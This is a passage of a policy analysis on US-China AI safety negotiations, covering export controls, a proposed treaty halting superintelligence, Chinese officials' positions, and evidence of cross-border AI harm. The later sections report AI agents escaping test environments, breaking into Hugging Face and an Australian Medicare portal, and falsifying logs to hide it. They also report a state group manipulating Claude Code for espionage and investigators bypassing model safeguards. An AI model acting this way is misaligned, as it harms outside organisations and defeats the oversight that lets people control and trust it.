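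The United States may also struggle to extend its lead as far as McGuire and Anthropic want. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the controls. Kumari adds that Chinese developers have learned to get more out of limited computing power. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components.

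McGuire replies that the controls become more effective with time, because each generation of models needs more chips. He told Mallaby that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would probably make about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the US company Nvidia this year. Its best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and by Huawei's own plans it will be seventeen times worse in two years. But he concedes that Chinese companies can learn more through distillation as American models improve. The November restrictions on overseas data centres close one of the gaps he and Anthropic complained about, so the next year or two should show whether the American lead grows.

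Even a much larger lead might not make China more cooperative. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted by Domino Theory, objects that Anthropic does not explain how deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He expects technical talks to become harder if Washington publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. The reaction to Amodei's essay supports his view. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Beijing might have made that accusation anyway, but a plan that combines safety rules with chip controls makes it easier to believe.

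A large lead could also frighten China into hostile action before any agreement is reached, though McGuire expects fear to make China comply with one. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that Beijing might see an overwhelming American advantage as leaving it little time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

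A race model described in a New Indian Express column casts doubt on using chip restrictions as pressure. The preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models two competitors whose choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's gain, the harm from a loss of control, and their confidence that the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is the danger Amodei describes. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. In the model, evidence of danger improves safety more than pressure does. The columnist points out that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

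McGuire's history also fits this result better than it fits his policy. He writes that US-Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that nine months later the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. On this account, a shared fright brought them to agreement, and he says Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. He rejects waiting for one because that would stake American security on a disaster. But convincing Beijing of the danger without a disaster mostly takes evidence and expert contact, which the parallel approach also offers.

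Another weakness in McGuire's proposal is that China could not get relief from export controls by adopting safeguards, however strict, because he would keep the controls out of the talks. Economic pressure normally works as leverage because the weaker side can end it by agreeing to terms. McGuire instead offers modest limits on US companies. These might satisfy a Chinese government that mainly feared American AI, but such a government would also badly want AI of its own.

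Two other writers would offer China more. According to Domino Theory, Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear power if they did not build a bomb. The United States and China would agree to keep dangerous AI from spreading, and other countries would receive AI on those terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from the view that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would have the United States threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. This threat is more useful in bargaining than pressure that continues whether or not China agrees, because China could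 avoid the penalty by agreeing.

McGuire told Mallaby that the Biden administration had considered managing AI jointly with China and rejected it as far riskier than keeping a lead. He thought China would take the technology and then break the agreement. He also argued that rivals can cooperate on safety without such a transfer, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on locks for nuclear weapons. That example supports his argument for narrow safety measures, which didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted. It offers less support for limits on capability, which would require China to give up its chance of catching up.

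### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

Treaty supporters think a lead gives too little protection, because the leader could lose control of its own system. In this debate, artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, though the Trump administration uses the phrase much more loosely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it until that can be done safely, potentially for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. They argue that governments would not accept even a 10 percent chance of extinction from any other technology.

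The draft agreement limits training by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a company uses to train a model. Each government would have to apply these limits to its own developers:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The limit is lower than the amount of training some existing models required. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. Companies could keep serving existing models to customers, but neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek could train a larger successor. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods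 keep getting more capability from each operation. Governments could change the limit later.

A developer that could not use more chips might still make its models more capable through better algorithms, so the coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to monitor. This ban would be harder to police than a limit on training, because a few people at a US or Chinese laboratory could break it by working on a new idea.

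Both governments would also have to find the AI chips already in their countries, track new ones and put large collections of them under inspection. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and about five years to reach the prohibited level. The chip rule would make secret frontier training very slow, but smaller unapproved projects could still go undetected.

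The rest of the world would have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would offer other states security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would put pressure on those that refused through sanctions and chip controls. As a last resort, the participating countries would disrupt a dangerous project. They would build up to the full agreement in stages.

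They acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and people would forgo useful AI. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Kumari reports that Trump, for example, opposes slowing down because, in his words, "whoever wins AI wins".

China also might not sign. Equal limits on future training would not make the two countries equal, because US companies would keep the stronger models they had already trained. If Salib is right about permanent second place, Beijing might object to a freeze as strongly as to a widening lead. But under a treaty the US would also give up something large, its chance to pull further ahead, so China would have less reason to see safety as a pretext. The Chinese government could find the treaty acceptable if it were convinced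 that superintelligence might kill everyone, but probably not if it were mainly worried about losing the race.

A formal treaty would also need Senate ratification, which is why Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI and have interviewed leading arms control negotiators, consider it a non-starter. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they also say that the technology to verify a Chinese halt is not ready. Scher and colleagues, however, think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The two presidents could announce a limit without the Senate, as Biden and Xi did on nuclear weapons, but a later US president could drop it just as easily, so a halt meant to last for decades needs a firmer commitment.

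### Whether safeguards at home are enough

The case for going beyond parallel safeguards is strongest if both countries keep accelerating. At McGuire's rate of doubling, a testing standard that took a year to write would be finished when models were eight times as capable as when the work began. Companies might pass every test and still build something that none of the tests covered. Scher and colleagues argue that regulators cannot write an adequate test for superintelligence because nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

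This argument applies mainly to loss of control. A treaty on new training would do little about a criminal who uses an existing open-weight model, or a company that runs today's agents carelessly. Those dangers require safeguards on systems already in use, whichever view of superintelligence is right. A government that signed the treaty would therefore still need most of the domestic rules that the parallel approach recommends.

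Amodei responds to calls for a halt by arguing that time helps only if researchers can use it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to show how more capable ones might deceive people or escape their limits. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes a year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a halt would leave those models available and give researchers decades instead of months. But a halt would also stop researchers from testing their methods on more capable systems, and the research bans might prohibit some safety work. Pacing avoids that problem, but it gives researchers much less time and requires companies to judge correctly, at each step, that the next model is safe enough to build.

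The Harris brothers expect an accident to bring the United States and China to negotiate. They imagine an AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million, after which Trump meets Xi to arrange a slowdown. They want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready by then. Scher and colleagues also want detailed measures prepared before leaders decide to act. Neither government would have to accept any limit now to do this work, so officials who doubt that a deal is possible could still begin it.

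## What Chinese officials and scholars want from the talks

American analysts wrote most of these plans, but each depends at least partly on what Beijing would accept. That is hard to establish because Chinese officials have stated principles for the talks but have not published an agenda. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) noted in September that this had left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). She and other Chinese scholars have gone into much more detail than the officials, but they do not speak for the government.

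### What officials have asked for

On 17 July, Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to safety. He asked countries to pass laws, monitor the technology, and set up early warning and emergency response systems. He also said they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in the July edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, collects such statements to show that China is willing to coordinate, so it has reason to pick the encouraging ones. But Xi said much the same to Trump at the White House on 24 September, when he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published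 by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Xi has raised concerns about misuse and loss of control. Both dangers can cross borders, so his concerns cover much of the risk that one country's AI can export to another. He has not said what either government should require of its developers. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Foreign Ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting also describes no agreed safety mechanism.

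Officials also want the United Nations at the centre of any worldwide rules. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that China was ready to discuss "robust rules" within a UN framework, according to the April edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative, as Geopolitechs describes it, rules should rest on broad consensus and not be set by a small group of countries. Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel but called the bilateral talks "an important pathway", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

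In the same answer, Guo said that relations with the United States should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xi used the phrase again in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That principle is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan in May to write in American practices and then roll them out to the world. But Beijing has not explained what reciprocity would mean for rules on companies. The same rules would burden the two industries unequally. For example, a rule to watch for suspicious users would be easy to follow for a company that hosts its model but impossible for one that publishes its model for download. Equal burdens would require different rules for different kinds of developer, and the two governments would have to agree on how heavy a burden each rule imposes.

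Finally, Beijing accuses Washington of describing ordinary trade and research as security threats in order to restrict them. Xi called this "overstretching the national security concept" in July. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the complaint to visiting Americans on 13 November, while calling for more dialogue and cooperation on AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

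### Why Beijing suspects containment

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, has cautioned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials fear this because they have watched Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. For example, if the two governments agreed that any model above a certain level of hacking skill was dangerous, Washington could cite China's agreement as a reason to deny chips to a Chinese company near that level, or to keep its models out of the US market.

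The Chinese account of those measures begins with the first Trump administration, which put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US suppliers need a licence to serve. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) then describes President Biden's "small yard, high fence", a policy of strict controls on selected technologies, and cites reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models outright. Xiao adds that this summer, after a debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms had distilled leading US models, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Ministry of Commerce criticised such proposals as double standards and "AI hegemonism".

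China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the chip export controls of 16 November. The rules require licences for shipments of certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempt companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Because the exemption depends on a company's nationality, a Chinese developer with excellent safeguards would have as much trouble renting the chips as a careless one. Chinese officials can therefore say, with some justification, that the controls do not reward safety.

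Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington announced the rules 11 days before the reported date of the November round, which is the timing she had warned against. That may have been a coincidence, and nobody has shown that it affected the meeting.

Chinese officials and state media reacted to the American calls for a slowdown with the same suspicion. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China Daily compared the proposed coordination among US companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo criticised "fearmongering". In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang, a non-resident scholar at Carnegie, said China's government sees a slowdown as an American effort to assert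 technological dominance.

China Daily has a point, since Amodei's plan has the democracies agree among themselves before they approach China. But a self-serving plan can still respond to a real danger, and a government that wants no limits can dismiss any safety proposal as containment. China's record suggests it objects less to delay than to Americans deciding on it. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, finished its rules.

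### How American AI looks from Beijing

In Beijing, the worry about exported risk is more often about US models that Chinese experts cannot examine, while American discussions often start with a Chinese open-weight model. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as potential threats to the computer systems behind China's essential services, CNA reports. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models' parameters private, so if a criminal used one of these models to attack a Chinese power company, the defenders could not run the model themselves to learn how the attack might proceed.

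Bessent said on 20 November that a US technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. Each government can therefore describe the other's companies as a source of risk from abroad, which gives both something to ask for in the talks.

American agents are another concern. After the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. An agent that could break into Hugging Face could presumably have broken into a Chinese company too. Xiao fears that a government might mistake such an accident for an attack and retaliate before anyone had found the cause.

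Chinese organisations that depend on American AI also fear hidden faults. China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba then barred its employees from using Claude. Xiao does not vouch for the finding, but treats the episode as part of a pattern of mutual distrust, along with American security measures against Chinese robots and power equipment.

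Limited access can also be a problem. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it found the more tightly restricted US models less useful for the forensic work and turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese developers promote open models partly because defenders can inspect and adapt them. Chen goes further and counts limits on technology exports among the main AI risks to China, according to the Bulgarian outlet Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*. Such limits differ from harm done by an AI system. But McGuire and Sheehan both want chips left out of safety discussions, and Chinese officials will find that hard if their security minister treats export limits as an AI risk.

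### What Chinese experts propose

An early step could be agreeing on what to call the risks. In May, Xiao proposed talks on terminology and risk frameworks, along with technical exchanges on safety evaluation, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

CISS and the Brookings Institution, which have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, have each published three reports on AI terminology, according to the Chinese edition of the CISS report *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Officials could start from those reports when agreeing on shared terms, but a definition that satisfies scholars may be too loose for officials to decide whether a company has to report an event.

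The two governments could also agree on levels of response to an incident without first deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. One government might notify the other when an agent left its test environment, call an urgent meeting if the agent entered a foreign network, and order the company to shut it down if it was damaging infrastructure. Like the incident channel, this would suit runaway agents better than open-weight models. A government could also assign an embarrassing incident to too low a level, and the other might not find out.

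Disclosure by companies would be harder to arrange. Beijing could argue that US companies should go first, since foreign experts can already probe China's open-weight models but not Mythos. But outsiders cannot tell from a model's weights what tests its developer ran or what it found. Thorbecke cites Concordia figures showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety evaluation results with a release over the past year. Chinese companies therefore also have information to disclose, and a simultaneous exchange of test reports would fit Beijing's principle of reciprocity better than having US companies go first.

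Xiao would divide the agenda into three parts. The first would aim to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could name types of infrastructure that deserve special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities involving AI. The second part covers malfunctions. A technical group would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, pre-release testing expectations, incident reporting and release practices. This part is the most relevant to company safeguards, and it overlaps with the exchange on testing that Bessent described in November. The third part covers social effects such as harm to children and lost jobs. Xiao thinks it may be the easiest place to show goodwill, but most of that harm stays inside each country, so progress there would do little to reduce risks that cross borders.

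For emergencies, she suggests that the relevant agencies start by naming contact points. Most people who understand frontier models work in companies and universities, but governments have the authority to manage a crisis, so both countries would have to connect these experts with officials before a more elaborate system could work.

### Where Chinese experts disagree

Concordia AI's newsletter summarises what scholars wrote around the May summit, and nearly all of them wanted talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already called in January for the government dialogue to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded CISS, had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. The scholars differ on how much the talks should cover. In May, Xiao called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow issues where both sides clearly share a risk.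 Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao would add employment, climate change, public health and ethics.

Sun also wants "red lines" that both countries can accept for AI in nuclear command systems, because he considers a total ban unrealistic. A fixed limit may be easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for an AI model whose hacking abilities are uncertain.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more wary of the United States. She supports exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red teaming, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her position would allow the two countries to discuss how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but the United States could not set the score that Chinese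 models must reach to be sold abroad.

They also disagree about who should lead. In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to move the world toward effective governance. Cai insists that governance cannot become a closed club of technological powers and must include developing countries.

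Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the hidden danger of human extinction is growing by the day. Chen's September essay does not mention extinction, according to Thorbecke's later column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. In mid-November, however, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's view, and it does not call for a slowdown. Still, a Chinese delegate who wanted to discuss loss of control could now cite a Party publication.

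### Whether the UN should come first

China's preference for the UN would delay any US-China obligations if Beijing insisted on a worldwide agreement first. Agreement among nearly 200 states could take years, and Trump has rejected "globalist regulation", so the United States, which has the strongest developers, might not join. Chinese negotiators could also deflect any request for pre-release testing by saying that it should be discussed at the UN.

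So far, Beijing has not applied the principle so strictly. It agreed directly with Washington to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and to the incident channel, and Guo described the two channels as compatible. But neither agreement requires a Chinese company to do anything, so it is unclear whether Beijing would also agree directly with Washington to a costly duty on companies.

The UN would be more useful once the two countries had an agreement to bring to it. Sun proposes this order for human control of nuclear weapons, with Britain, France and Russia joining the existing US-China understanding before it enters UN discussions. Company safeguards could follow the same order. The two governments might first agree to notify each other when an AI agent escapes, then offer the same arrangement to other countries, whose networks are just as exposed. Beijing might also accept a duty more easily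 if it could present that duty as a Chinese contribution to worldwide rules.

### What "secure and controllable" means

Xi said in July that AI should be "secure and controllable". American officials could easily endorse those words but might mean something different by them. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. Xiao observes that Washington has also been combining the two, in the administration's June executive order and memorandum on AI security. The two governments differ more over what they are trying to secure and who should have control.

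Chen put "political security" first among his six AI risks, according to Vesti. He feared that hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread messages that threaten the political system. By that standard, an American chatbot that accurately answers questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could be a security problem, even if it passed every test of whether it would help someone with weapons. American officials would not accept a duty to fix that. They have their own worries about control and have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. They may distrust a model because the Chinese state can fully control it, which is the same reason Beijing may consider it secure.

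Chinese and American concerns are much closer on AI agents. In May, Chinese regulators listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent likewise said the talks could cover uncontrollable agents, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Thorbecke also reports Concordia's finding that the rise of agents has shifted Chinese concern from what AI systems can say to what they can do. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

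The two governments could therefore jointly promise "secure and controllable" AI while still disagreeing about censorship and foreign technology. Negotiators could avoid much of this dispute by describing specific events instead, such as an agent entering a foreign computer network without permission, or a model giving a novice working instructions for a pathogen. Each government could then keep its own rules on political content, and an American company could report such an event without adopting Chinese censorship.

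## The evidence that company systems cause harm across borders

Washington and Beijing each call the other's AI companies dangerous, and the public record supports some of these accusations much better than others. AI agents have broken into real computer systems, and spies have used a hosted model against organisations around the world. There is no public record of an AI company's system causing mass casualties abroad.

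The table ranks the four routes across a border by the strength of the public evidence for each, and separates real-world harm from what models have done in tests.

| Rank | Route | Harm outside tests | Results from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents acting outside their limits | Break-ins that both developer and victim confirm, with little lasting damage so far | Long, multi-step attacks on practice networks |
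| 2 | Misuse of hosted models | A spying campaign against about 30 organisations, on the provider's account | Investigators got past the safeguards of four leading US models |
| 3 | Misuse of open-weight models | An American accusation without public evidence | Weak refusals in an older Chinese model; hacking skills a few months behind the leaders |
| 4 | Copying and theft | Commercial loss to US developers, but no known injury to the public | No direct evidence of danger from a copied model |

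A low-ranked danger can still be serious. If someone used an open-weight model to make a pathogen, the harm would be far worse than anything an agent has done so far.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their test environment and looked for the test answers on other people's computers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide the attack by falsifying logs.

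The break-in was serious, but it is only weak evidence of harm across borders, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, and that it was contacting the owners. It did not name the services or say which countries they were in.

A clearer cross-border case had happened three weeks earlier, on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, says that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. In the Medicare portal, it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of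 files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the breach may still be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

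| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the Australian government |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the break-in, and its security team had a record of it for at least the last 29. It emailed the warning to an address for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but his government had also failed to notice the break-in for nearly three months.

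Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and announced it four days before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI could have known sooner, because its staff had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

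These delays would limit a US-China incident channel, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Suppose the agents had broken into a hospital network in Chengdu on 11 July. Chinese officials could have spent nine days investigating an intrusion from American computers while OpenAI did not know it was the source. If they had asked the US government, it might have denied responsibility in good faith.

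Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, two American research organisations, to review the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and the break-in in Australia. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The statement may well be correct, but OpenAI's security team did not record the Medicare case until the following weeks.

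Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief Ukrainian report that does not name the companies. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon attacked real websites in October while the evaluation company Trajectory Labs was testing it, according to *污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (2026) in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

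The companies behind all these break-ins are American. Neither OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack nor the Australian government's statements name a Chinese victim, though some of the affected services have not been identified and could include a Chinese one. For now, a Chinese official who wanted to show that American AI agents endanger other countries would have to point to the Australian case.

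### Spies and hackers using hosted models

The largest documented misuse of a hosted model also involved an American product, but the alleged attackers were Chinese. In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had manipulated the tool into trying to break into roughly 30 organisations around the world. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. An American company's product therefore put organisations outside the United States at risk, even if Beijing was behind the campaign.

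Anthropic published its findings in November 2025, about two months after it noticed the activity. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial security team of a Russian company, summarised the research as showing that AI automated 80 to 90 percent of the process, while people checked the quality of the work and made small adjustments. Kaspersky thought the research might publicly mark the start of an AI cyberweapons race.

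Kaspersky's summary does not independently confirm Anthropic's findings. The records that would show how much of the work Claude did are on Anthropic's computers, so outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic has mixed incentives in describing the campaign, which showed that its safeguards had failed but also that its model was powerful and its staff were watching. The attribution to the Chinese state is harder to check than the misuse.

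Iranian hackers have also used an American model. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group called CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT while looking for industrial equipment to attack, according to The Times of India's *How AI may have handed Iran's proxies a map to US infra*. The group did not need AI to do damage, since in 2023 it had broken into a Pennsylvania water authority with a default password.

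State-backed hackers have remained interested in AI since then. In August 2026, *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) described a new report on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to improve its malware.

Tests confirm that hosted models' safeguards can fail. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and used the models to plan terrorist attacks on densely populated cities and electricity infrastructure. Science and Technology Daily cites the report to defend Chinese models, but the finding is the US government's own. The report shows that the models would help, but not how much better the plans were than what the investigators could have produced without AI.

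### The claim that a Chinese model was behind the French refrigerator attacks

Bessent's main example of a dangerous Chinese model comes from France. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration equipment at about 700 French businesses, mostly supermarkets, and turned up the temperature. Food spoiled and at least 15 fires broke out, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reported that the hackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". A second wave in early November hit more than 100 establishments across Europe, and French blood bank staff had to move some stock to other cold stores.

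On 9 November France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran rejected the accusation. Three days later Bessent said of the attack, "That was a Chinese model," at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that Chinese models were dangerous because they had no guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* notes that he did not name the model.

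France did not cite an AI model among its grounds for blaming Iran. French investigators linked the attackers' online infrastructure to earlier activity by Shahid Kaveh, matched the pattern of the intrusion to its other hacks and found traces of Farsi. Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados* adds that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran. The French report does not attribute the second wave to anyone. The attack on the blood bank came during that wave, and Bessent's accusation also covered it.

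Chinese commentators have pointed to the missing evidence. In Yin (2026), *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, a Global Times article, Huaqiao University professor Hu Qimu questioned the basis of the claim. Science and Technology Daily says that none of the reports and warnings from the French, American, German and Swedish cyber agencies mentions a Chinese model. Both newspapers are defending their country's industry, but the published French grounds support them on this point.

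Bessent may be relying on intelligence that he cannot publish. If the hackers downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own computers, its developer would have no record of its use, and investigators might find no trace of it either. The lack of public evidence therefore does not rule out the use of Chinese models.

Washington would have to show both that the hackers used an AI model and that it helped them do something they would otherwise have found much harder. The second point seems doubtful here. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that the attack appeared easy, and the maker of many of the units said that several were obsolete or running outdated software. A British cyber official, quoted in the Chinese newspaper, said that the hackers had exploited known flaws in old devices and did not need advanced AI.

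The French report also names CyberAv3ngers as one of Shahid Kaveh's front groups. OpenAI had already reported that CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT, so if the French report is right, public evidence connects the unit to an American model. That evidence does not show that the unit used ChatGPT against the French shops, but it makes it hard to present the unit's use of AI as a Chinese problem.

On 20 November, Bessent made the broader claim that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. Taken literally, this is wrong, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only four months earlier.

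China's Ministry of State Security had already drawn a different lesson from the French attack, advising operators in an article on 28 October to use strong passwords, keep industrial controls off outside networks where possible and switch off unneeded remote access. These measures would help regardless of which country's model a hacker used, or whether the hacker used one at all.

### What tests show about open-weight models

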